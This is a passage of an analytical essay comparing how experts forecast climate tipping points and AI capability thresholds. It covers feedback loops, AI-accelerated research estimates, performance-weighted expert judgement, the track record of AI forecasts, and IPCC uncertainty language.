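Net zero means people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. On paths that reached net zero by 2100 and stayed there, temperatures kept falling and the median risk stayed below 2%. Paths that reached net zero but later returned to positive emissions had similar risks by 2300 but much higher risks after 50,000 years, because the ice sheets had time to respond. Even holding warming at 1.5 °C, with no overshoot, led to a long-run risk above 50%.

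The 45% is lower than the 93% that Deutloff and colleagues gave for Greenland alone under SSP2-4.5, partly because they counted an ice sheet as soon as its loss was committed, while Möller and colleagues counted it only once its state had passed the halfway point. Neither ice sheet had more than an 11% chance of passing that point by 2300 in any scenario. Most of the risk by then came from the AMOC and the Amazon, which change faster.

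Möller and colleagues left out the carbon that tipped elements would release and the extra warming they would cause. Deutloff and colleagues included carbon from thawing permafrost and Amazon dieback, which raised the average probability of triggering by at most about three percentage points. Following SSP2-4.5 instead of SSP1-2.6 raises that average by 36 points. The carbon feedback is therefore a good benchmark for a weak loop, since a forecaster who ignored it would be only slightly wrong.

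### Davidson's model of AI-assisted research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a much stronger feedback loop to Cotra's forecast. Its central question, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, is how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do 100%. Before AI reaches that final threshold, it does a growing share of the research on algorithms and chips, which makes effective compute grow faster. Impressive AI products also attract investors, who pay for larger training runs.

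One of the main parameters is the gap in effective compute between the two thresholds. Davidson's estimate ranged from one to nine orders of magnitude, with most weight around four. To get the upper end, Davidson took the distance between the AI of the time and Cotra's median for human-level AI, which was less than 12 orders of magnitude, and subtracted three because existing models seemed far from doing 20% of jobs.

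The return to research is how much AI software improves for a given amount of extra work. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the software's efficiency, the return is above one, and progress can keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. This return corresponds to the loop gain in an ice sheet.

Davidson gave a rough example of how strong the loop could be. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose a doubling has become 100 times harder by the time AI matches human researchers, so it takes four million researcher-years. A company that had just trained such an AI could use a tenth of its training compute to run 100 million copies. If their work simply added up, the copies would finish the doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson's own figure was about a month.

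Their work wouldn't simply add up if they had to wait for experiments or for people. Davidson represented this with a standard formula from economics,

Y = (½ · A^ρ + ½ · B^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is research output, A is the input that AI makes plentiful, B is everything else, and the equal weights are chosen here for simplicity. Davidson set ρ to −0.5, based on similar cases in the economy. With that value, ten times as much A raises output only 2.3-fold, and an unlimited amount raises it 4-fold.

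Davidson's model estimated that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing 100%, reaching human level in 2043. Davidson expected superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all mental work) 1 to 12 months after that. The acceleration disappeared under the model's conservative settings, or if adding more researchers in parallel barely helped. Davidson also guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance in about 2034, roughly a decade after the actual surge in chip sales that followed ChatGPT.

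### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

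The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger speed-up for researchers. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find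 as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of roughly 10-fold for researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold, although such self-reports are easy to get wrong.

Anthropic's capability threshold for this situation applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026 the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. People can therefore disagree for months about whether a company has crossed a threshold while the loop is speeding up its research.

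*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated one part of research by having AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight research tasks, while a second AI model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts did the same job, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with 2.3 times less computing time (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

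The quality of the final results, however, grew at a steady rate, doubling about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a component new to the literature. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, as often happens in real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. AI seems to be getting much faster at matching what good researchers can already do, but improving more slowly at going beyond it.

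### Whether compute holds the loop back

A company with ten times as much research labour still has to run its experiments on the chips it owns, which could limit how much the extra labour speeds up progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took Anthropic's speed-up as evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because progress had doubled even though, in his view, only labour had accelerated. He still thought a shortage of compute could slow the loop later.

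Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the premise. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments also use compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, tripling progress requires a 7.4-fold rise in labour if compute for experiments stays fixed, but a 4.2-fold rise if that compute doubles. Allowing for added compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

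If Tadepalli is right, AI may still be the reason the company bought or reassigned the chips. But the loop would then depend on the supply of chips, which grows more slowly than software can improve and which governments can regulate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, though they think it has been rising. They also warn that AI might accelerate only at narrow skills such as optimising code, which would bring some thresholds closer and leave others where they were.

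The 9% doesn't include better choice of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their own results, the loop became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, but only in a laboratory with no human researchers. If human researchers still accounted for a third of research spending, the loop was self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

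*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough, because otherwise either the remaining human tasks hold everything up or a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The estimated return is 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. That figure is 85% for the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and zero for the fifth with the slowest. Researchers disagree widely about how quickly algorithms improve, so it is also unclear whether the loop gain is above one. The 49% is probably too high because the model leaves out experimental compute.

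### What the loop does to the dates

Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (10-fold) a year, the first threshold is two orders of magnitude away, and the second is three beyond that. At that rate, the first crossing comes after two years and the second after five. If crossing the first threshold doubles the growth rate to two orders of magnitude a year, the wait between crossings falls from three years to 18 months, and the second comes after 3.5 years. A forecaster who assumes that crossing the first threshold won't change the growth rate would predict the second crossing 18 months too late.

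If growth doubled again after every further three orders of magnitude, the waits would be 3 years, 1.5 years, 9 months and so on. Their total would stay under six years however many thresholds there were, which is what an intelligence explosion means mathematically. With returns below one, growth might double once and then slow down.

A forecast that allows for a speed-up can still be wrong if it treats the timing of the speed-up as independent of the later threshold. Suppose the first threshold is equally likely to be one or four orders of magnitude away, and the second is always three beyond it. The second crossing then comes after either 2.5 or 5.5 years. Averaging over trajectories and thresholds separately would add two impossible cases, an early speed-up with a distant second threshold and a late speed-up with a near one, which both give four years. The average date would still be right,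 but the estimated chance of crossing the second threshold within three years would be 25% instead of 50%.

In the invented example with a median threshold of 10³⁴ FLOP, the chance of a crossing by 2030 was 35% if the recent trend continued. If METR's lowest speed-up, 1.1, applied to effective compute from now on, the chance would rise to 41%. A speed-up of 1.4 would raise it to 58%, and a speed-up of 2 would raise it to 85%. Even the smallest of these increases from the AI loop, six percentage points, is twice the three points that the carbon feedback adds.

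Jaffe and Sherburn show how much a real forecast depends on the loop. They put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model and used Kokotajlo's August settings for everything else. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The result assumes that AI gets better at choosing which problems to work on as quickly as it gets better at designing experiments, which they didn't measure.

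### Several thresholds at once

Dependence between thresholds changes the chance that the world crosses at least one of them. For two thresholds,

P(at least one) = P(first) + P(second) − P(both).

Suppose two thresholds each have a 40% chance of being crossed. The chance of crossing at least one is 64% if they are independent, and 40% if either both are crossed or neither is. In both cases, the average probability is 40% and the expected number of crossings is 0.8. Deutloff and colleagues' 62% average therefore doesn't depend on whether thresholds tend to be low or high together, but the "at least one" figures from Kriegler and Möller do.

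An average that leaves out a causal link is still wrong, because the link changes the individual probabilities. If losing Greenland's ice makes an AMOC collapse more likely, leaving out that link understates both the probability of the collapse and the average. The link does not change the chance of at least one crossing if it acts only after Greenland has tipped, because the world has already crossed one threshold by then.

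AI thresholds probably depend on one another more than climate thresholds do, because an error in the estimated speed of algorithmic progress affects all of them. Suppose five dangerous capabilities each have a 35% chance of becoming possible by 2030. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 88%, and the chance of all five about 0.5%. If they all had the same threshold, both chances would be 35%.

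## How far the experts can be tested

The probabilities in both fields come largely from people's judgement, and some people judge uncertainty much better than others. A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often things happen. For example, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and her 90% ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten. A single forecast can't test this, because if an oceanographer gives the AMOC a 30% chance of collapsing and it collapses, 30% may still have been reasonable. Testing calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and almost none exist for climate tipping points.

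### Test questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke's solution was to test experts on other questions from their own field (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). Analysts add about ten questions whose true answers they know, or soon will, but the experts don't. The experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for every question. Each expert's test answers then determine how much weight that expert gets on the real questions.

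Analysts calculate an expert's weight by multiplying two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for information. Statistical accuracy is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. That chance is 0.07 if three of the ten true values lie outside the expert's 90% ranges, 0.01 if four do, and 0.002 if five do. The full method also checks that the true values fall evenly on either side of the medians. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because otherwise an expert could do well with ranges too wide to be useful. Analysts give no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off.

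Suppose two invented experts, Anna and Ben, each give ten ranges. One of Anna's misses the true value, and four of Ben's do, so their accuracy scores are 0.65 and 0.013. Ben's ranges are narrower, so his information score is 2 and Anna's is 1. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.65 for Anna and 0.026 for Ben, so Anna gets 96% of the weight and Ben gets 4%. If Anna puts a 30% chance on the AMOC's threshold being below 3 °C and Ben puts 80%, the combined estimate is 55% with equal weights and 32% with performance weights. If Ben had missed only three, his weight would be 18% and the combined estimate 39%, so a single test question can matter a good deal.

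Most experts do badly on such tests. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies with about 320 experts, of whom only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05. About a third scored below 0.0001. Experts' ratings of one another don't help, since they follow experience and publications rather than performance. Weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies when analysts held back some of the test questions to check the weights.

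### The ice-sheet study

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used Cooke's method with 22 specialists at two-day workshops in Washington and near London. The specialists answered 16 test questions and gave ranges for snowfall, melt runoff and the flow of ice into the sea, for Greenland and for West and East Antarctica. They gave separate ranges for warming of 2 °C and 5 °C by 2100. Fixing the warming in this way, as Kriegler's corridors did, kept their views on emissions out of the answers. They discussed the questions as a group but answered privately, and few changed their answers after seeing provisional results.

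Eight experts passed the accuracy cut-off of 0.01. Their performance-weighted answers give a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 26 cm by 2100 at 2 °C of warming, with a 5–95% range of 3 to 81 cm. At 5 °C, the median is 51 cm and the range is 7 to 178 cm. By 2200, the 95th percentile at 5 °C is 7.5 metres.

Weighting mainly narrowed the ranges. Equal weights gave ranges roughly twice as wide as the strictest weighting, which would have kept only two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose a looser cut-off to include experts from both workshops, and the resulting combination did almost as well on the test questions as the strictest weighting.

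Weighting can also move the central estimate. An earlier exercise asked nine experts how much sea level would rise by 2100 with 3 °C of warming. Equal weights gave a median of 58 cm and a 95th percentile of 112 cm. Performance weights, which left only two experts with any weight, gave a median of 31 cm and a 95th percentile of 72 cm. A town that built its sea wall for the 95th percentile would build it 40 cm lower if it used the performance weights.

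How much this should reassure the town depends on the test questions. One question from an earlier study asked how much mass Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in a particular year. Someone who can judge how uncertain to be about Icelandic ice may still be badly wrong about whether Antarctic ice cliffs will collapse. In 2012, experts scored in the same way gave a narrower range for 3.5 °C of warming than the 2018 group gave for 2 °C. Between the two studies, research had drawn attention to processes that could speed up ice loss. A good test score in 2012 hadn't ensured that the experts allowed for what they might learn in the next six years.

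### Corals, the nearest case to a test

Forecasts about the tipping points themselves can rarely be scored, because an ice sheet can pass its threshold decades before anyone can tell. Climate scientists therefore sometimes use their judgement to correct for overconfidence. Lam and Majszak give the example of the IPCC, which describes the range covering 90% of model results for temperature as only "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66%.

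Warm-water corals come closest to a test because they can die within a few years. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025) says the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 scientists, found that these reefs "are now passing their tipping point". Tim Lenton, who led the report, said "we're now almost certain" in AFP's *World's coral reefs crossing survival limit* (2025). Some of the reasoning, given in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025), is that warming is now about 1.35 °C, above the central threshold estimate of 1.2 °C, and that the single year 2024 was above the upper estimate of 1.5 °C.

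The threshold range alone doesn't support "almost certain". A log-normal curve with a median of 1.2 °C and 99% of its probability below 1.5 °C gives an 89% chance that the threshold is below 1.35 °C. One hot year adds little, because the thresholds refer to long-term warming. Much of the remaining confidence must come from observed coral deaths.

According to The Guardian's *Planet's 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached, report says*, some experts questioned the claim, including one who thought reefs could remain viable at higher temperatures. Observations can't easily settle this until the temperature stabilises or falls. If the threshold is 1.2 °C, reefs will go on dying because they have passed it, but many will also go on dying if it is 1.8 °C, because the sea keeps getting hotter. The predicted outcome is also imprecise. The report warns that reefs won't survive "at any meaningful scale",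 while the Stockholm Resilience Centre adds that small refuges may remain.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about the experts' accuracy. Treated as bell curves, the 2022 and 2025 ranges for corals imply chances of about 31% and 89% that the threshold is below 1.35 °C. If the reefs have tipped, the later estimate looks better, but a 31% chance is high enough that the crossing wouldn't show the 2022 estimate was wrong. The 2025 estimate also came from the same assessment that announced the crossing, so the announcement isn't an independent check on it.

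### The record on AI

AI forecasts often resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. The table shows the probabilities forecasters gave to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
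| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions weren't independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all four scores. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If the results always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The four results in the table are therefore closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. This is also a problem for using Cooke's method on AI forecasters, because ten benchmark questions may amount to only two or three independent tests.

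Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast did much better than the typical individual and slightly better than the no-change rule, but no better than the trend rule. The forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen, so they weren't just cautious about technology in general. For its 2024 cost, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50.

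Newer forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

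Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they expected within six months took six to 18. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

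Todd's own early forecasts were too slow largely because it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. They often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%, though the median forecast for a hacking test was 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

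Overconfidence is easier to show than slowness because it can be visible before any questions resolve. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) asked people for 90% ranges on questions such as how AI would rank in a programming contest. They could have answered "between 0 and 100%", but their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the true value.

### From benchmarks to capability thresholds

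Benchmark forecasts mostly test whether a forecaster has the speed of progress right. The record is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated that speed, so anyone using their dates should probably move them earlier. It is much weaker evidence about how much progress is still needed to reach a threshold such as automated AI research.

In mathematics, AI systems began solving open problems soon after they succeeded on the FrontierMath benchmark. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Success on benchmarks has not led to a large effect on growth or employment so far, however. Todd and most other forecasters predicted this correctly, even where their benchmark forecasts were far too low. Anyone who had forecast the benchmarks perfectly and inferred a large economic effect from them would have been wrong about the economy.

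Colson and Cooke say that test questions in Cooke's method must closely resemble the real ones, because experts' results on general-knowledge questions don't predict how they do in their own field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how most superforecasters qualified through their accuracy in tournaments on geopolitics. Their skill there lasted for years, but it evidently didn't carry over to forecasting the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were.

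Threshold questions are also often conditional, such as what AI could do with a given amount of compute. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among those where nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters do. A more direct test is due in 2030, when a tournament question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

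### Why the dates are decades apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65%, according to the news site Digg. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

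The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Removing the assumption means multiplying each chance by 0.8, which lowers the chance by 2039 to roughly 20% and moves the date by which the chance reaches 50% to around 2057.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Legg's minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would therefore delay it. The panel also had to predict when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

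Wording alone can move a forecast by 69 years. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 when the question asked about every task and 2116 when it asked about every occupation. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have quoted the task result far more often, so the public has mostly seen the earlier date.

But forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The lower quartile was 30% and the upper quartile 81%. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. All three groups expected this task length to reach three to four hours by the end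 of 2026, but METR measured just over three hours before the survey closed. A panel that expects progress too late on a precise software question is probably somewhat late on AGI too. We can't know how much of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's would remain until Legg and the panel answer the same question.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Climate panels may over-represent worried scientists, as Kriegler and colleagues acknowledged about their own survey. Bamber and colleagues limited this bias by choosing experts based on their recent publications, but they couldn't control who accepted. Of the 31 people invited, four couldn't come and five didn't want to, and nobody knows how those five would have answered.

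The people on AI panels often have more at stake. An employee of an AI company may own shares whose value depends on investors expecting rapid progress. A safety researcher's funding depends on people taking the danger seriously, and an academic who has called AI overhyped for years has a reputation to protect. Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is convenient, because Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. However, Todd also counts several personal misses.

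Company leaders have the strongest financial reason to exaggerate, yet their forecasts came closest in Todd's scoring. They may know more than others, since they see models before the public does. But a group that always predicts fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast. Only a period of slow progress would show whether company leaders know more or are simply more optimistic, and there hasn't been one since the scoring began.

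A mixed panel is the most common remedy. LEAP's second survey included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks, as well as 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the four expert groups. This suggests that working in industry doesn't by itself distort people's answers much. It also means mixing the groups did little to correct their shared mistake, since the panel as a whole underestimated the pace of AI progress.

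Published reasoning seems more useful for finding shared mistakes. LEAP's experts wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys, and Epoch AI used written explanations to investigate what went wrong with the hacking forecast. If most of a panel assumes that a recent acceleration will fade, explanations let readers see that assumption and decide whether to believe it, which a median alone doesn't. LEAP's explanations are probably less detailed than those from Zickfeld's interviews, since its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with five to seven hours for each interview.

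Declared interests are easy to collect, but listing shareholdings in an appendix won't change a forecast. A panel could instead publish separate medians for people who own shares in AI companies and people who don't, and do the same for people whose jobs depend on concern about AI risk. If the medians were close, readers could worry less about financial bias and more about errors that everyone shares. If they were far apart, readers could use the resolved questions to see which group had been more accurate, at least on the speed of progress.

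## Telling the public and policymakers about uncertain thresholds

Most people who hear about a threshold see only a word such as "likely", a colour on a chart or a single year, not the probability distribution behind it. Climate scientists have spent more than two decades working on rules for summarising uncertainty in these ways and still disagree about some of them. AI forecasters share few such rules, so the same forecast can reach a minister as a firm date, a warning or a reason to wait.

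### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC describes uncertainty on two scales. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "more likely than not" above 50%, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The confidence scale, which Armstrong McKay and colleagues used to grade their ranges, describes how strong and consistent the evidence is.

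The IPCC keeps its likelihood and confidence scales separate because a probability doesn't show how much anyone knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and everyone can be very confident in that figure. If the best estimate of the AMOC's threshold, 4 °C, is the median, the AMOC also has a 50% chance of tipping at 4 °C. But confidence in the estimated range is low, and a few new model runs could change the figure a lot. The IPCC normally gives a likelihood only where its confidence is high.

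Armstrong McKay and colleagues used a simpler rule for their 16 ranges. They call crossing a tipping point "possible" once warming passes the minimum of its range, and "likely" once warming passes the best estimate. The table applies both sets of words to Greenland, using the log-normal curve fitted to its range of 0.8 to 3 °C.

| Warming | Chance of having crossed | IPCC likelihood term | Armstrong McKay's rule |
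|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 16% | Unlikely | Possible |
| 1.4 °C | 43% | About as likely as not | Possible |
| 1.6 °C | 56% | More likely than not | Likely |
| 2 °C | 76% | Likely | Likely |
| 2.8 °C | 94% | Very likely | Likely |

Between 1.5 and about 1.8 °C, tipping is "likely" under the simpler rule but not under the IPCC's terms, because the simpler rule uses "likely" from 50% and the IPCC from 66%. The simpler rule also uses the same word at 1 °C and 1.4 °C, although the probability nearly triples. However, it doesn't need a probability curve, whereas anyone who uses the IPCC's terms for Greenland has to assume one.

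Readers don't always interpret the IPCC's probability terms as intended. In experiments that David Budescu and colleagues published in 2009, people thought "very likely" meant a probability well below the IPCC's minimum of 90%, even when they could look up the scale. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

In November 2025, scientists preparing the IPCC's next assessment met in Paris with the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research. The participants objected to the term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", which officially includes outcomes whose probability nobody knows. Readers naturally assume that someone has assessed the probability and found it low. The participants suggested "high impact potential" events instead. WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026) records their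 recommendations, which are not IPCC policy. Kopp and colleagues had made the same complaint and proposed "unknown-likelihood" for specialists and "potential surprises" for the public.

### Charts of rising risk

The IPCC's best-known risk chart consists of vertical bars called burning embers. Each bar represents one kind of risk, and its colour changes with warming from white (no detectable risk) through yellow and red to purple (very high risk). IPCC authors judge the temperatures at which each change happens and rate their confidence in each judgement. In the 2022 assessment, the bar for large-scale changes such as ice-sheet loss went from moderate to high risk between 1.5 and 2.5 °C.

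A gradual change of colour is a good way to show an unknown threshold. A bar for Greenland alone might begin to colour at about 0.8 °C and deepen steadily up to 3 °C, with no edge that a reader could mistake for the tipping point. But readers can't get a probability from the bar, because its colour combines how likely the loss is with how bad it would be, so a small chance of a catastrophe and a near-certain moderate loss can be the same shade of red.

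The participants in Paris wanted the next assessment to consider separate bars for individual tipping systems, and pairs of bars showing the risk with and without tipping. They also recommended storylines, which describe what would follow if, for example, the Amazon died back or the AMOC collapsed. A storyline lets planners prepare for an event without inventing a probability for it. But a vivid storyline can make the event seem more probable than the evidence supports.

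Pictures of how tipping works can mislead in a different way. They often show a ball in a valley, and Dechert and colleagues point out that viewers may mistake the valley for a literal landscape. A single ball in one position also can't show tipping by chance, where scientists know only how probable each position is. Dechert and colleagues recommend stating whether a picture shows a single system or many possible ones, but they haven't yet tested their own designs on readers.

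### The case against "tipping points"

Kopp and colleagues accept that the underlying changes are worth studying, but they object to the label "tipping point," which they think confuses people and doesn't help them act.

Critics of the term "tipping point" first argue that it covers too many kinds of change. Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 bestseller *The Tipping Point* led the public to expect tipping points to be both sudden and self-sustaining. Ice-sheet loss is self-sustaining but slow, and summer sea-ice loss seems to be neither sudden nor self-sustaining. Researchers have since applied the term to migration, electric cars and food waste.

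Abrams and colleagues, who include several leading tipping-point researchers, agree that people overuse the term. They propose reserving it for changes with self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. They keep the word "point" partly because it can also mean a moment in time, which they consider useful for communication. Tim Lenton, one of the group, told the news site Grist that Kopp's paper misrepresented earlier efforts to define the term and could leave readers thinking tipping points don't exist.

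Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, note that some scientists use "tipping point" for the threshold and others for the transition that follows. People then expect the change as soon as the threshold is crossed, but it may come much later, or not at all if the overshoot is brief. They propose defining a "tipping event" instead, which scientists could test for in observations. The participants in Paris also shifted the emphasis from the point to the system that tips. Since the term's defenders are still revising its definition, Kopp and colleagues seem right that the term confuses people. This confusion is a good reason to say which meaning is intended, but not to doubt that some parts of the climate have thresholds.

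They also argue that urgency doesn't produce action. People respond best to threats that seem certain and close, but tipping points are uncertain, global and hard to recognise as they happen. Governments tend to change policy after a visible disaster, as New York did when it spent heavily on adaptation after Hurricane Sandy. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. Lenton replied that, in his experience, the idea of tipping points helps people understand the risk.

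Some researchers worry that politicians use uncertainty to delay action. According to the climate news site Carbon Brief, the scientist Johan Rockström said in a 2025 panel discussion that language around uncertainty lets politicians "kick the can down the road". This is a real danger, but hiding the uncertainty would only postpone that danger until somebody noticed.

Kopp and colleagues also think that uncertain thresholds make poor targets. An enormous effort to stop at 1.49 °C might be reasonable if scientists knew that several systems would tip at exactly 1.50 °C, but nobody knows that. On the Greenland curve, stopping at 1.49 rather than 1.50 °C lowers the chance of crossing the threshold by about 0.7 percentage points. That is worth something, but only about as much as avoiding the hundredth of a degree before or after it.

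Global Tipping Points draws the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty and calls for governments to develop measures aimed specifically at preventing tipping. It warns that up to five tipping points could be crossed between 1.5 and 2 °C of warming. Kopp and colleagues ask what governments would do differently if they knew a tipping point was near. Some coastal planners already allow for a rapid collapse of ice sheets. For most other tipping points, Kopp and colleagues see few options besides faster emissions cuts, which are justified anyway, and emergency attempts to cool the planet. Advocates of tipping-point governance would have a stronger case if they could name more measures that governments would not take otherwise.

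Finally, if people expect abrupt change at 1.5 °C and nothing obvious happens when the world passes it, they may trust the next warning less. Research on weather warnings has found this false-alarm effect, but Kopp and colleagues say its application to tipping points is a hypothesis that still needs testing. *From trends to optimized forecasts* raises a similar concern about precautionary warnings and recommends stating probabilities and their limits openly. When time is short, forecasters could first publish the facts that a decision depends on, then the detailed assessment.

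Many coral reefs are already dying, which complicates the prediction that nothing will happen and makes the wording of warnings more important. Scientists who say that reefs "have tipped" risk raising a false alarm if some survive. They can be partly right if they instead give a probability and describe the expected losses.

### How lay readers respond

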